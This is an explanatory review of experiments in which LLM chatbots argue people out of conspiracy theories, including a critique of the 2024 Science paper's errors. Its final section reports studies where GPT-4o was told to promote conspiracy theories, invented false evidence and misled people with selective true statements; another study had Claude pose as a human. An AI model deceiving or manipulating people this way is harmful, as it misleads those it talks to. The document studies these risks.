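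Intentions are easy to state, so the researchers also tried to measure something closer to behaviour. They had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asked whether the participant would sign it. But many of the petitions supported the theory. For example, the model wrote a petition demanding more openness about aliens for someone who thought the government was hiding them. Other people checked 404 of the petitions, and most readers agreed that a petition opposed the theory in only 49 percent of cases. The researchers discarded the measure, so the experiment provides no evidence that the conversations changed what anyone did.

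### How accurate the chatbot was

A model told to persuade might invent evidence, and most participants could not have checked it during an eight-minute conversation. The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims in example conversations on the 11 main kinds of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 as true and one as misleading, and found no political bias in any.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo did not persuade people mainly by making things up, but it can't show that errors were rare enough to ignore. A check of 128 claims could easily miss a false-claim rate of 2 percent. At that rate, if a conversation contains a dozen claims, about a fifth of conversations would include a false one. Checking claims one by one also can't reveal what the chatbot left out. In the conversation about the Miami mall, most of its points began with "could" or "might", so there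 was little that a fact-checker could mark as false.

Some participants named a conspiracy that really happened. In Study 2, GPT-4 Turbo classified 1.2 percent of the conspiracies participants named as highly plausible. The researchers read these and found that all were real. They included MK-Ultra and the Gulf of Tonkin incident, in which US officials justified the war in Vietnam by citing a naval attack that did not take place. The chatbot's instructions made no exception for true theories, so it was supposed to argue these people out of them as well.

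Among participants who described a true conspiracy, belief rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group. Rand took this as a sign that the chatbot was "essentially following facts". But the group contained fewer than 20 people, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, so we can learn almost nothing from this result about how the chatbot affects belief in a true conspiracy. The researchers also report a clear difference between this group and everyone else (p = 0.001). That is surprising, because a comparison can't normally be more precise than the less precise of its two estimates. The calculation probably assumed that the small group's answers varied about as much as everyone else's.

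The wider pattern gives Rand's reading some support. Belief fell by 16.3 points for the theories that GPT-4 Turbo rated most implausible and by a non-significant 5.5 points for those it rated fairly plausible. However, the same model rated the theories and conducted the conversations. If it had wrongly rated a true theory as highly implausible, it would have argued hard against that theory, and any resulting fall in belief would have counted as a success.

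### The expression of concern

In February 2026 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, gave the paper its annual prize for the most outstanding article. Costello told Bittel, in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, that the effect was four or five times larger than the team expected, so they rechecked all the data. They evidently missed some problems when they did so.

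In May the researchers told *Science* about problems with the paper, and in June the journal published an editorial expression of concern. This notice, which is less serious than a retraction, warns readers about a paper while the editors look into it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had learned that some of the paper's exact values were hard to reproduce from the public dataset. When they investigated, they found that their published analysis code applied different screening rules from those described in the paper, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public data.

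The participant counts in the accepted manuscript are inconsistent, so readers could have seen that something was wrong with the screening. For Study 1, the manuscript lists 1,190 people who began the survey. Subtracting those who left or whom the researchers excluded at each stage gives 753, but the manuscript reports 774. The samples for the two studies add up to 2,327, but the abstract gives 2,190.

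Costello and colleagues sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that none of the findings or conclusions would change. On 29 September 2026 the researchers added corrected files to the paper's public archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The corrected files cover 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2, down from 774 and 1,553 in the original. Of the 2,094 people in the corrected files, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation.

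The revised abstract in the archive still reports a reduction in belief of about 20 percent that lasted two months. It doesn't include corrected versions of the more exact figures, such as the 16.8 and 12.3 points. By early December 2026 *Science* had not published a correction or lifted its notice, so the corrected results still rest on the researchers' own account.

The main finding is very unlikely to depend on these errors. In both studies the original effect was more than ten times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Study 1 lost about 3 percent of its sample and Study 2 about 13 percent, and the people removed would have had to be very unusual to account for an effect that large. Borderline results are more likely to depend on the errors. The effect on people who cared most about their theory had a confidence interval that began at 0.3 points, so adding or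 removing a few dozen participants could change whether it counts as significant.

Fresh data are a better safeguard than a second analysis of the old data, because they can't contain the same spliced rows. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who had no stake in the original paper, told Retraction Watch that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The article gives no sample sizes or effects, so it is unclear how closely their results matched the original. Nyhan thought the episode showed that journals should rerun authors' code on their data before accepting a paper.

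The original paper's main text also presents a small extra sample as a replication. The researchers recruited it from a survey company whose respondents tend to be inattentive, and only 211 of the 901 people who entered passed the attention checks. Belief fell by 11 points among the 101 people the researchers analysed. All of them had a debunking dialogue, so the sample has no control group and is weaker evidence than the main text suggests.

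### Visitors to the public website

When the paper came out, the researchers opened a website, debunkbot.com, where anyone could argue with the chatbot. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined the data from the site's first four months. It had attracted more than 30,000 visitors, though most left before finishing a conversation. Of those whose ratings Dollman analysed, 61 percent were less certain of their theory afterwards, 17 percent were more certain and 23 percent did not change their rating.

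These figures have no control group, so they can't show how much of the change came from the chatbot. Some people would have given a different number the second time whatever they had read, including some of the 17 percent, so the figures don't show that the chatbot pushed one visitor in six deeper into a conspiracy theory.

The visitors were also an unusual group. They were 89 percent white, 68 percent leaned towards the Democrats, and more had a doctorate than had stopped at high school. About a third withheld their data, and Dollman noted that people suspicious enough to do that are the ones researchers would most like to study. Others were plainly not serious. The site invited people to test their beliefs against an AI, and Dollman thought this might encourage them to treat the conversation as a contest.

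The ratings are less reliable than those in the experiment. The most common pattern was a rating of 100 both times, which 9 percent of people gave. Another 6 percent gave 0 both times, so they didn't believe the theory they had entered. The slider started at 50, so anyone who clicked through without moving it appears in the data as undecided both times.

In a commentary published with the paper in *Science*, Bence Bago and Jean-François Bonnefon asked whether conspiracy theorists would be willing to talk to such a chatbot. Rand thought they would, because many aren't embarrassed by their beliefs and could be invited on conspiracy forums or through search advertisements. In the paper, the researchers were more doubtful about entrenched believers. The people who came to the website after reading about it in the news were mostly from groups that Dollman describes as the least associated with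 conspiracy theories, so reaching committed believers would probably take active recruitment like Rand's.

Dollman also tried the chatbot himself and found a fault that would not show up in the averages. The site has a second version for people who disagree with experts, and there he entered the claim that ketogenic diets have health benefits beyond cutting calories, giving it a 55. The chatbot argued against him as though he were certain of something ludicrous. Dollman suggested that a better chatbot would try to bring people's confidence to the level the evidence supports, even if that sometimes meant raising it. The instructions in the *Science* experiment were almost the same as the website's, and they too only allowed the chatbot to argue for lower confidence. If a participant gave a 60 to the idea that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, the chatbot would have tried to lower that number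 even if 60 was reasonable.

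## What makes debunking conversations work, and on which beliefs

In the debunking dialogues of 2024, a chatbot that participants expected to be neutral wrote to them politely and at length, answered the reasons they had given for their belief, supplied facts and let them reply. Any of these could have lowered their belief. It matters which one did, because a well-informed person could supply the same facts but wouldn't benefit from people's trust in machines.

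### Eight versions of one conversation

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these influences by changing one feature at a time. In their first study, they randomly assigned 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to one of eight versions of a conversation with GPT-4. The standard version closely followed the 2024 experiment. The table shows how far average belief fell in each version on the 0-to-100 scale, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

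| Version | What the researchers changed | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Inform only | Told the chatbot to inform, not persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Short replies | Told the chatbot to be as brief as it could | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Debate | Told participants they were having a debate | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Open purpose | Told participants the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
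| Plain summary | Left participants' evidence out of the sentence they rated | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
| Early rating | Asked for the first rating before participants described their evidence | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |
| No facts | Told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

GPT-4 reduced belief about as much when the researchers told it only to inform people as when they told it to persuade them, and it still gave relevant facts and counterarguments. Asking for short replies cut its output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and the number of factual claims from about 26 to 18, without weakening the effect.

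Participants who thought they were talking to a neutral AI might have been less guarded. To test this, the researchers presented one version as a debate and, in another, told participants the chatbot's purpose beforehand. Neither change made a detectable difference.

Another two versions tested whether the way belief was measured had exaggerated the effect. The sentence that participants rate usually states their theory and often includes their evidence for it. Someone rating a sentence about jet fuel and the twin towers might therefore lower the rating after giving up the point about the fuel, but still believe in the plot. But belief fell just as far when the sentence left out the evidence, so people were conceding more than a detail. Asking for the first rating earlier, in case writing out the evidence had affected it, made no detectable difference.

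Only the no-facts version clearly weakened the effect. In it, GPT-4 still said the theory was false but had to argue without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning. Belief still fell by 3.8 points, but part of that drop probably has nothing to do with persuasion, since belief also fell by 1.4 points among people in the second study who chatted about something unrelated. An earlier version of the paper, *Just the facts* (2025), described the no-facts effect as null. In the revised analysis, it is small but statistically significant. In the trolley experiments, by contrast, ChatGPT's advice worked just as well without its arguments.

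However, the no-facts instruction also changed other parts of the chatbot's messages. When GPT-4o rated the opening messages in four of the versions, those in the no-facts version contained far more stories and metaphors than the standard ones, and more about the harm that conspiracy beliefs do. The comparison therefore shows that evidence and reasoning work better than stories and moral appeals, but not exactly what they would add to an otherwise identical conversation.

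The study was also too small for any comparison with the standard version to reliably detect a gap of less than 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. For the open-purpose version, the best estimate is a loss of 1.8 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 6.1 to a gain of 2.5. That range includes a halving of the effect, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found when they showed people a political chatbot's instructions.

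### One message instead of a conversation

The second study tested 903 Americans using GPT-5.2, a much newer OpenAI model. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a standard debunking dialogue and by 11.8 points after a single message that answered the participant's reasons and allowed no reply. The researchers estimate that the single message kept 79 percent of the dialogue's effect, with an interval from 58 to 101 percent. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on a back-and-forth exchange, though the exchange may add something.

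This counts against several explanations that rely on conversation, such as the idea that people change their minds because they feel heard or because repeated answers wear down their objections. A conversation could still have a more lasting effect than a message, since the comparison used ratings taken immediately afterwards.

Costello and colleagues also analysed what the chatbot wrote and what participants in the first study said about it. Larger falls in belief were associated with factual argument rather than with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. These correlations don't show that the facts caused the change, because the chatbot will have more facts to cite against a theory that is easy to refute, and such a theory is also easier to give up. People's own explanations aren't very reliable either. In the trolley experiments, participants underestimated how much ChatGPT's advice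 had influenced them.

### A chatbot that only asks questions

The "street epistemologist" chatbot seems to contradict this. It asked people about their reasons and doubts and offered no facts, yet their belief fell. Part of that fall may have been ordinary drift, and the participants were probably easier to move than most believers, because the researchers left out anyone who was completely certain.

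Even among these people, reflection did not work on everyone. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* reports no significant change among people with the strongest general tendency to see conspiracies behind events, or among those who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate. The researchers suspect that the second group answered the question about importance by saying how sure they were of their view. In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, belief fell among people at every level of initial certainty, including the most certain fifth.

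The early-rating version gives a rough measure of how much reflection contributes. People who gave their first rating before writing out their evidence averaged 82.5, and those who gave it afterwards averaged 80.5. That difference could be due to chance, and an effect of more than about 5 points is unlikely given the data. This suggests that reflection alone explains little of the effect of a debunking dialogue, although writing down reasons is a milder exercise than answering a chatbot's questions about one's doubts.

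### Whether people think they are talking to a machine

People may listen to a chatbot because they think a machine has no political side, or because admitting a mistake to a machine is less embarrassing. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested these explanations in a preregistered experiment with 955 people. All of them talked to GPT-4o for two rounds, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. They also varied whether GPT-4o wrote in its usual way or imitated a person.

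About half of the participants discussed a conspiracy theory, and their belief in it fell by 10 points. The others had not named one, so they discussed another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim, and their belief fell by 5 points. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. The experiment had no comparison group that chatted about an unrelated topic, so a point or two of each fall may be drift rather than an effect of the debunking.

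Participants didn't necessarily take "expert" to mean a human. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45 percent clearly referred to a person in their closing comments, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. A rough calculation from the published interval for the difference between the two kinds of belief suggests that the experiment rules out a label effect of more than about 4 points, but a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed, particularly as many people didn't believe the label.

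A Dutch and German team (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) then found a difference. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, they recruited 554 people in the US and the UK who had negative attitudes to Covid-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argued with them for three rounds, except for a control group, which chatted with it about the fire service. Some of the people it argued with knew it was an AI. Others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To keep up the pretence, the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

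Belief fell by 7.1 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by 12.9 when they thought they were talking to a human, while it rose by 0.8 in the control group. The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting people to find a machine less threatening and more neutral. Instead, participants rated the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves. But they gave these ratings after the argument, and people may call someone neutral because they have come to agree with them.

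The gap between the labels may be smaller than it looks. The researchers excluded 87 people, about a third of the human-label group, because they doubted that they had talked to a human. No one in the AI group could be excluded for the same reason. People who see through a deception may be harder to persuade. If those 87 had changed their minds as much as the AI group did, the gap would shrink from 5.9 to about 4 points, and if they had not changed their minds at all, it would be less than 2. The deliberate spelling mistakes may also have made the messages seem odd to people who knew that a machine had written them.

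Ballot and colleagues suggest that the two experiments had different results because people are warier of AI on health matters, and perhaps warier of it in general than they used to be. But the difference may be small, since both results are compatible with a small disadvantage for the AI. In both experiments, the argument worked even when people did not believe they were talking to an AI.

Trust in AI still helps. When Costello and colleagues pooled their second study with the two from 2024, each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with an effect about 2 points larger. Among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the effect was still 10.7 points. A chatbot's apparent politics may matter more than the fact that it is a machine. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people led by the researchers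 to see a chatbot as biased found it less persuasive (d = −0.31) and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

### Antisemitic theories

Most of the theories in the 2024 experiment were not about a group the believer disliked. Someone who dislikes Jews has a further reason to believe that Jews secretly control governments, and facts about governments do not remove that dislike. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, an Anti-Defamation League report by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, describes a preregistered experiment from January 2025. The 1,224 participants were Americans who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events.

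Some participants had a debunking dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others chatted with the model about working from home. A third group read only a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, without any argument against it. The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated chat (d = 0.64) and by 9.3 points more than the bare statement (d = 0.46). That is close to the effects in the 2024 studies.

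The bare statement therefore had an effect of about 4 points. The no-facts version of *Just the Facts*, in which GPT-4 also told people they were wrong without giving good reasons, had a similarly small effect. Rabb and colleagues point out that the statement also showed what the researchers disapproved of, so it should have worked nearly as well as the dialogue if people had merely been giving the desired answer. This is some of the better evidence in this field against a demand effect, but it isn't conclusive, because someone who has just lost an argument may feel more pressure to give way than someone who has read a statement.

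The dialogue had less effect on people who believed the antisemitic theories most strongly and on those who viewed Jews least favourably. Overall, it did not significantly change how favourably participants viewed Jews, but most had not viewed them unfavourably to begin with. Among the 266 who had, the dialogue raised favourability by 7.3 points more than the unrelated chat did, on a 100-point scale. The researchers had planned to examine how the effect varied with initial attitudes, so this result is more credible than one picked out afterwards, but the group was fairly small.

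About five weeks later, 896 participants answered again. Among those who had discussed their theory with Claude, belief had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 and was now 70.3, so 80 percent of the drop remained. But belief in the control group had also fallen in the meantime, so less of the drop can be credited to the dialogue. The researchers estimated that 49 percent of the effect survived, using a method that tracks how far each person's immediate change predicts their later one. When they simply compared the groups, the effect was still significant for belief but not for attitudes to Jews. In the 2024 experiment, belief showed no sign of recovering after two months.

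### Theories about events a few days old

A chatbot arguing about the moon landings can draw on decades of rebuttals. When a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania in July 2024, nobody had yet written rebuttals to conspiracy theories about the shooting, and almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. Within days, some people believed that Trump's campaign had staged the shooting, and others believed that his opponents had arranged it.

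*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that began three days after the shooting. Of the 789 American participants, 472 held a conspiracy belief about it. Half of the participants had a debunking dialogue of at least five rounds with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A quarter read a fact sheet with 15 sourced points about the shooting, and the rest argued with the model about cats and dogs. The researchers ran a larger, preregistered version with Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025, about a week after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

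| Result | Trump, 2024 | Kirk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a conspiracy belief | 472 | 1,042 |
| Fall in belief beyond the unrelated chat's, in points | 7.0 (d = 0.38) | 7.5 (d = 0.37) |
| Fall in belief beyond the fact sheet's, in points | 5.6 (d = 0.32) | 6.5 (d = 0.35) |
| Rise in trust in the official account beyond the unrelated chat's, in points | 2.4 (not significant) | 5.1 |

The effects are roughly half as large as those on older theories. The scarcity of evidence may be one reason, but the samples also differed. Here the researchers counted people as believers if GPT-4o judged their written answers to be conspiratorial or possibly conspiratorial. In the first experiment, the "possibly" group rated the claim of a cover-up at only 48.5 on average, so their ratings had less room to fall.

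In dialogues about the Trump shooting, when little was known, a smaller share of Gemini's sentences offered evidence and reasoning than in dialogues about well-known theories. A larger share urged caution until more was known, asked questions or recommended reliable sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and Gemini's approach in those dialogues was closer to its usual one. But in 34 of the conversations about Kirk, Gemini wrongly claimed that he had not been murdered, presumably because its training data predated his death. Only seven of those conversations were with people who held a conspiracy belief about the killing, and leaving them out did not materially change the immediate results.

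The follow-ups asked about new events. Two months after the first shooting, police caught another armed man near Trump, and the researchers questioned 270 of the earlier believers about that incident. The first version of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2025) reported that those who had talked to the debunking chatbot were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about it. This probably overstates the effect, because in the revised paper it is the odds that were halved. If 50 percent of the comparison group believed that the truth would stay hidden, about 32 percent of the debunking group would have.

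The Kirk follow-up was larger and less encouraging. Among 872 people who returned a month later, the dialogue had no significant effect on belief in conspiracy theories about a recent attack on a church in Michigan. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower than in the comparison groups (p = 0.044), but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for who had chosen to return. In the revised paper, the researchers therefore call the evidence for a lasting, general effect only suggestive.

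### The 2020 election

The belief that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election was tied to party loyalty and, by 2024, to an upcoming election. Before that election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed such claims. In one type of conversation, the chatbot answered the participant's specific claim with relevant information. In the other, it also tailored its arguments to the participant's values.

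Conversations that appealed to people's values and conversations that did not both lowered belief more than an unrelated chat or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. The two did not differ significantly, so appealing to values added no detectable benefit. If loyalty kept these beliefs in place, an argument that respected the believer's values should have had an advantage. Belief fell most among the strongest deniers. Their belief also had the most room to fall, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that facts persuade only the half-convinced.

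### Facts, reasoning and tailoring

Relevant evidence and argument explain these results best. Removing them took away most of the effect, and no other single change clearly did. Calling what the chatbot supplied "facts" is slightly misleading, because the no-facts version prohibited reasoning as well as evidence. After the Trump shooting there were few facts to offer, but the chatbot still had some success by pointing out how little anyone knew. The evidence also doesn't have to be true, because *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

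Tailoring is probably important too, but the evidence is indirect. In the antisemitism experiment, 112 people discussed the "Great Replacement", the idea of a plot to replace white populations with immigrants. Of the claims they made in support of it, 60 percent were made by only one person, so a standard leaflet would leave most of the claims unanswered. The fact sheets about Trump and Kirk, which resembled standard leaflets, lowered belief by only about a point more than a chat about pets did.

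However, the fact sheets listed what was known about the event without arguing against any theory, so they may have failed for lack of argument rather than lack of tailoring. In an earlier experiment on genetically modified food, cited in the street-epistemology paper, a chatbot did no better than a plain list of the same arguments. To test whether tailoring matters, researchers could show some believers a rebuttal written for another believer in the same theory, but none of the experiments here did this. If that rebuttal worked nearly as well as one written for them, tailoring would matter less than having a good rebuttal at all.

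Chatbots don't seem to need warmth to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Ballot and colleagues had a second copy of Claude rewrite every reply to sound human. The instructions, reproduced in the paper's supplement, told Claude not to compliment participants, say it understood why the theory was appealing, or begin by acknowledging the other side. Belief still decreased under both labels. Boissin and colleagues used a similar style for half of their participants and found no significant difference from GPT-4o's usual style. None of these experiments tested an openly rude chatbot, so they don't show whether rudeness would weaken the effect.

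Ballot and colleagues defined conspiracy beliefs loosely, so some of the falls in belief are hard to count as successes. Their examples included the claims that Covid-19 was just a regular flu, which requires no conspiracy, and that the virus came from a laboratory, which may be true.

### Who ran the experiments and who took part

Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-wrote *Just the Facts* and the papers reporting the experiments on the expert label, antisemitism, the two shootings and the 2020 election. *Human-AI dialogue research*, by the same three researchers, lists 16 papers from their team on dialogues with AI, including some on climate change and vaccination. Using the same questions and procedures makes the results easier to compare, but a flaw in those procedures could affect them all, and the 2024 paper did have screening errors.

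Ballot and colleagues therefore provide independent evidence as well as a finding about labels. They borrowed the prompts and the procedure but collected and analysed their own data. In their experiment, a chatbot that participants knew to be an AI lowered belief by 7.9 points more than the control chat did (d = 0.63). The street-epistemology experiment also came from an independent team, but it tested a different method.

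Nearly all the participants were American. Ballot and colleagues also recruited in Britain, but that is a weak test of whether the method works elsewhere. Boissin and colleagues note that models are trained mainly on English-language and Western sources, so their information and style may suit other countries less well. A chatbot may have little information about a rumour in a small country, and official sources there may be less trustworthy.

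There is also little evidence about committed believers, because most participants came from paid online panels. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, the effect was 9.8 points among people who called their theory very important to them and 14.7 among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 7.3 points among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely shared the belief. These groups may be harder to persuade than average, but they are not activists. The surveys didn't ask about what someone who runs a conspiracy channel has to lose, such as an audience and perhaps an income.

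People who would never start such a conversation are harder still to study. Even some paid participants left when the chatbot began to disagree with them. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the debunking dialogue, compared with 3 in the unrelated chat, which had half as many people assigned to it. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, 5.1 percent left the dialogue before giving a second rating, compared with 0.8 percent of those who received a single message. The researchers still found clear effects when they counted the missing people as unmoved, but people outside an experiment are not paid to stay.

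Besides advertisements, Rabb and colleagues suggest reaching believers through search engines, social media or people they trust, and warn that some may think the chatbot is part of the conspiracy. A single message might suit reluctant people better than a conversation, since it requires less effort from them and appears to keep most of the effect. But participants in the experiment first had to write down their theory and why they believed it. Many people already do this in public posts, but none of these experiments tested uninvited replies to such posts.

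## Chatbots instructed to argue for conspiracy theories

In the debunking experiments, chatbots changed people's minds mainly by supplying relevant evidence and argument. The same method could persuade people of a false conclusion. A chatbot that can list two dozen facts against a theory within a few minutes can list as many apparent facts for it, and few people could check either list during the conversation.

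In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues compared chatbots that debunk a conspiracy theory with chatbots instructed to argue for it, which they call "bunking". Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with one or the other.

### Starting with undecided people

To compare promotion with debunking, the researchers looked for people who were neither believers nor sceptics. The 2024 experiment had tested believers, whose ratings were already so high that a chatbot arguing for their theory could hardly have raised them. Testing promotion on sceptics and debunking on believers wouldn't have been a fair comparison, because the two groups differ in much more than their opinion of one theory.

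The researchers asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, with their reasons for believing and doubting it. An LLM screened the answers and gave anyone who expressed firm belief or rejection one more try. Participants then rated a one-sentence summary of the theory from 0 to 100, and the analysis included only people who gave it between 25 and 75. The average rating in the first study was 55.

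A computer randomly assigned half of the participants to each kind of dialogue. All of them knew they were talking to an AI and could send it up to ten messages. Afterwards they rated the theory again. Those who had heard arguments for the theory then learned that the chatbot might have misled them, and had a second conversation in which a chatbot corrected the false claims from the first.

An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true, with the rest in between. Promoting a theory therefore nearly always meant arguing for something false.

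### Equal effects in both directions

Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without most of the safeguard training that makes a model refuse some requests. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o. In both studies, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. Study 3 used the standard model with a truth constraint, an instruction to persuade using only accurate claims. The table shows the average change in belief in points, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

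| Study | People | Rise after promoting | Fall after debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | 13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1) |
| 2, standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | 12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) |
| 3, standard GPT-4o with truth constraint | 818 | 4.6 (2.5 to 6.6) | 11.0 (8.7 to 13.3) |

In the first two studies, promoting and debunking did not differ significantly, and the data are precise enough to rule out a large advantage for either. In Study 2, for example, the confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.6 points in favour of debunking to 1.7 in favour of promoting.

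These changes correspond to effect sizes between 1.0 and 1.2. As in the 2024 experiment, the effect sizes look larger because the starting ratings fell in a narrow range, with a standard deviation of only about 11 points. Measured in points, the changes are similar to the effect in the second of the 2024 studies.

Removing the safeguards made little difference because they had hardly restrained the model. When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, standard GPT-4o argued for it in 97 percent of dialogues, the same share as the modified version.

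One participant in Study 2 was unsure whether the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated the idea at 49. GPT-4o endorsed the idea and invented evidence for it. The participant's messages went from tentative worry to "we need to stand up to people in power", and the rating rose to 99. The participant was then told in a second conversation that the trails are contrails, and the rating fell to 10. Few people moved this far. Someone who goes from 49 to 99 to 10 in a single sitting probably didn't hold any of these views very firmly, and the averages may also reflect weakly held views.

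### Small and large changes

Debunking and promoting changed belief by the same amount on average in Study 1, but the changes were distributed differently. Debunking moved 16 percent of participants by 40 points or more, while promoting moved only 7 percent that far and produced more small changes. Costello and colleagues interpret this as evidence that promoting dialogues convinced many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking dialogues convinced fewer people but led them to give up the theory more completely.

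Part of this difference comes from the limits of the rating scale. Participants had to start at 60 or below to rise by 40 points, and at 40 or above to fall by 40. The average starting rating was 55, so if the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of participants started too high to rise that far and about a tenth started too low to fall that far. Among people with enough room to move, the shares who moved that far would be about 18 percent for debunking and 10 percent for promoting. Debunking would still have produced more of the largest changes, but by a smaller margin than in the published figures.

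The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data. They suggest that truth might have an advantage when people change their minds in a lasting or consequential way, but they did not measure whether the large changes lasted.

### Checking the claims one at a time

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, the researchers had one LLM split the chatbots' messages into separate claims. A second LLM, made by Perplexity and able to search the web, rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The first three studies produced 95,707 claims, about 35 per conversation. Many only gave context or hedged, so the main analysis used the 12 or 13 per conversation that were concrete, checkable and relevant to the theory. The table counts a claim as false if it scored below 40.

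| Study | Average accuracy, promoting | Average accuracy, debunking | False claims, promoting | False claims, debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 77.2 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 67.5 | 87.0 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 85.6 | 89.9 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In Study 2, a typical promoting dialogue contained almost three false claims, while debunking dialogues averaged about one for every two dialogues. Yet the promoting chatbot was about as persuasive as the debunking one, so participants evidently didn't recognise most of the false claims or didn't hold them against it. The chatbot without safeguards also used false claims when debunking, even though the conclusions it argued for were mostly true. It made them more than twice as often as the standard model did, with no detectable difference in persuasiveness.

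These error rates are much higher than the one the human fact-checker found in the 2024 experiment. That is unsurprising, since the chatbot was allowed to invent things, but the new rates also come from a Perplexity model rather than a person. The researchers cite earlier work in which the model mostly agreed with professional fact-checkers. Conspiracy theories might still be unusually hard for it to check, because its web searches will find many pages repeating the official account, and it may give a low score to a true but obscure detail.

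### What the truth constraint changed

With the truth constraint, dialogues promoting conspiracy theories raised belief by 4.6 points, about 60 percent less than in Study 2. Debunking dialogues worked nearly as well as before. GPT-4o made far fewer false claims, so it could tell true claims from false ones well enough to follow the instruction, and many of its earlier false claims were not mistakes.

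Weaker arguments are only part of the explanation. An earlier version of the paper by Costello and colleagues, which covers the first three studies, reports that the chatbot failed to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of the promoting dialogues in Study 3. In some of these it began by defending the theory, then presented accurate information and argued against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these dialogues. Given the overall average, belief must have risen by about 8 points in the rest. By this rough calculation, about half the reduction came from the chatbot changing sides and half from less persuasive arguments. The split is uncertain because the chatbot may have changed sides mostly on theories that were hard to defend anyway.

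The researchers also recruited the samples for Studies 2 and 3 separately, so the constraint may not account for all of the difference between the studies. The comparison within Study 3 doesn't have this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a promoting or a debunking dialogue. In that comparison, debunking was clearly more effective.

Operators choose whether to include a truth constraint, and someone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory would leave it out. The researchers present the experiment as a proof of concept, not as protection against determined misuse. The constraint would be more useful to operators who want a persuasive chatbot but don't intend to mislead anyone, such as charities or campaigns.

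### Misleading with true statements

Even under the truth constraint, the chatbot made people somewhat more inclined to believe theories that were nearly all false. Costello and colleagues think it did so partly by paltering, or misleading someone with true statements. To give an invented example, a chatbot arguing that the US government staged the 9/11 attacks could point out that military planners once proposed staging attacks and blaming them on Cuba. The proposal was real, but it doesn't show what happened in 2001, and the chatbot could leave out that the government never carried it out.

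In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers looked separately at the quarter of conspiracy-promoting dialogues in which the chatbot's claims were most accurate. Belief rose in these too, by 13.4 points in Study 1, 9.7 in Study 2 and 8.2 in Study 3. The chatbot therefore didn't need many false claims to be persuasive. However, the researchers had not assigned accuracy at random, so the most accurate dialogues may have been about theories with more true material to draw on, which would also make those theories easier to promote.

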